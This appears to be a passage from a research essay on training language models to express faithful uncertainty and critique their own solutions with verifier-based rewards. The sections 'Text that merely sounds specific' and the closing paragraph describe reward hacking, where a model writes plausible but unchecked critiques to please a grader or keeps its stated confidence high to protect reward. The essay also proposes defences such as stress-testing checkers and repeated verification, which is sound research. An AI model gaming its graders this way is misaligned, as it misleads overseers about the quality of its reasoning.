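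Some work with a similar aim rewards only numbers. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, train a model to state a confidence after each sentence. The main target is not whether the sentence is true but how consistently the model repeats the claim when it answers again, although smaller parts of the reward cover accuracy and ordinary calibration. The model also predicts what share of its confidences are close to their targets. If the prediction is F and the true share is G, the accuracy of this self-judgment is

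Z = 1 − (F − G)²

When a response's confidences match their targets better than average, training multiplies that part of the advantage by 1 + Z. If four of five confidences are close to their targets and the model predicts 0.6, Z is 0.96 and the factor is 1.96.

The table shows how well the model's stated confidence matched its consistency on ten sets of questions. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The last column covers a version in which another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, replaces the numbers with phrases such as hedges.

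| Model | Untrained | Without the factor | With the factor | With hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Accurate self-judgment may not explain all of Qwen3-8B's large gain, because the method multiplies the advantage of good responses by 1.75 even when the prediction is off by 0.5.

Human raters preferred the hedged text to an earlier method's output in 95% to 98% of comparisons, on measures such as naturalness and helpfulness. But the reward doesn't apply to the hedges, and they express only how sure the model is. If the model answered 71 to the film-club problem every time, a confident tone would count as faithful. Liu and colleagues' method can therefore make the wording agree with the number, but it doesn't require the model to give a reason for doubt.

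### Text that merely sounds specific

Grading the text could teach the model to write what the grader rewards. It could cite a step number in every analysis and add a plausible objection, such as a missing justification, without checking anything.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) shows how this can happen with simpler checkers. It built realistic bugs into programs that verify math answers, tool calls and code, then searched for ways to exploit them and found outputs with high reward and low correctness. These checkers follow fixed rules, so the experiment doesn't show how easy it is to exploit a language model that grades prose, but prose can contain many more kinds of plausible errors.

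The paper recommends attacking a checker before training with it. The swap test would suit a checker of uncertainty analyses. One could give it analyses of other solutions to the same problem, or correct analyses with the step number changed, and count how many it approves. The number of correct analyses it approves matters equally, because a checker that rejects everything would also reject all the faulty ones.

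Repeated checks help too. Kong and colleagues accept a proof only if all eight runs of their verifier accept it. This raised the share of invalid proofs rejected from 77.0% to 85.0%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81.4% to 79.4%. A grader could apply the same rule to reported faults and reward a report only if every run confirms the fault. The rule guards against random lapses, but not against a weakness that all the runs share.

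### Where the labels would come from

All the graders above depend on expert judgment at some point. Kong and colleagues, for example, used about 2,000 expert annotations to train their verifier. Automatic substitutes can fail badly. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports a very low F1 on ProcessBench for a model trained on automatically generated step labels, and the best result for a model with large-scale step annotations.

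Shao and colleagues offer the strongest reply to this objection. To label a new proof, they run the verifier many times and have the meta-verifier check each analysis that reports a fault several times. An analysis counts as valid if most of its checks confirm it. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score. If no check confirms any fault, it gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are left out. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues replaced human labeling entirely with this procedure, and they found that its labels agreed well with expert judgment.

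Newer models may make the first step easier. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra marked errors in other models' reasoning without seeing the correct answers. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, confirmed 42 of 48 sampled errors but found only 33 of the 42 proposed corrections valid. No human checked the sample. It contains only errors that GPT-6 Astra reported, so it can't show how many errors GPT-6 Astra missed.

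Outside mathematics, a grader can check factual text by looking up each claim, as in LoVeC. Long software tasks are harder to check because current models have low accuracy at locating failures, so their labels would often point to the wrong step.

### Solutions with nothing wrong

A reward for naming faults could also do harm when a solution has none. The RLCR model solves 68.7% of the Big-Math problems, so if it criticized a step in every solution, most of those criticisms would be false alarms.

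Strong verifiers already tend to be too strict. In tests by Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, for example about conventional omissions or choices of notation. Training can make the problem worse. When they added difficult examples, most of which contained errors, to the training data, their own verifier's acceptance of valid proofs dropped from 66.1% to 56.8%. Adding about 1,200 repaired, correct proofs raised it to 81.4%.

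An analysis can be specific without naming a fault. Shao and colleagues instruct their model to discuss the key steps or the steps it doubted, and to explain why each correct one seemed doubtful and why it is right. For the film-club answer of 63, such an analysis might point to the subtraction of 6 and explain that the sum counts each of the trio's 3 films three times. A reader would learn where a mistake was most likely and could check that line. However, the grading rules exclude positive remarks, so the meta-verifier wouldn't penalize an error in this explanation.

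Some right answers also rest on flawed reasoning. The calibration reward is calculated the same way for these as for other right answers, so a model that finds a real gap and lowers its confidence loses reward. It would do better to describe the gap and keep its stated confidence high, since that confidence is only about the answer. A reader could easily think this is a contradiction unless the analysis explains that the answer is probably right despite the gap.
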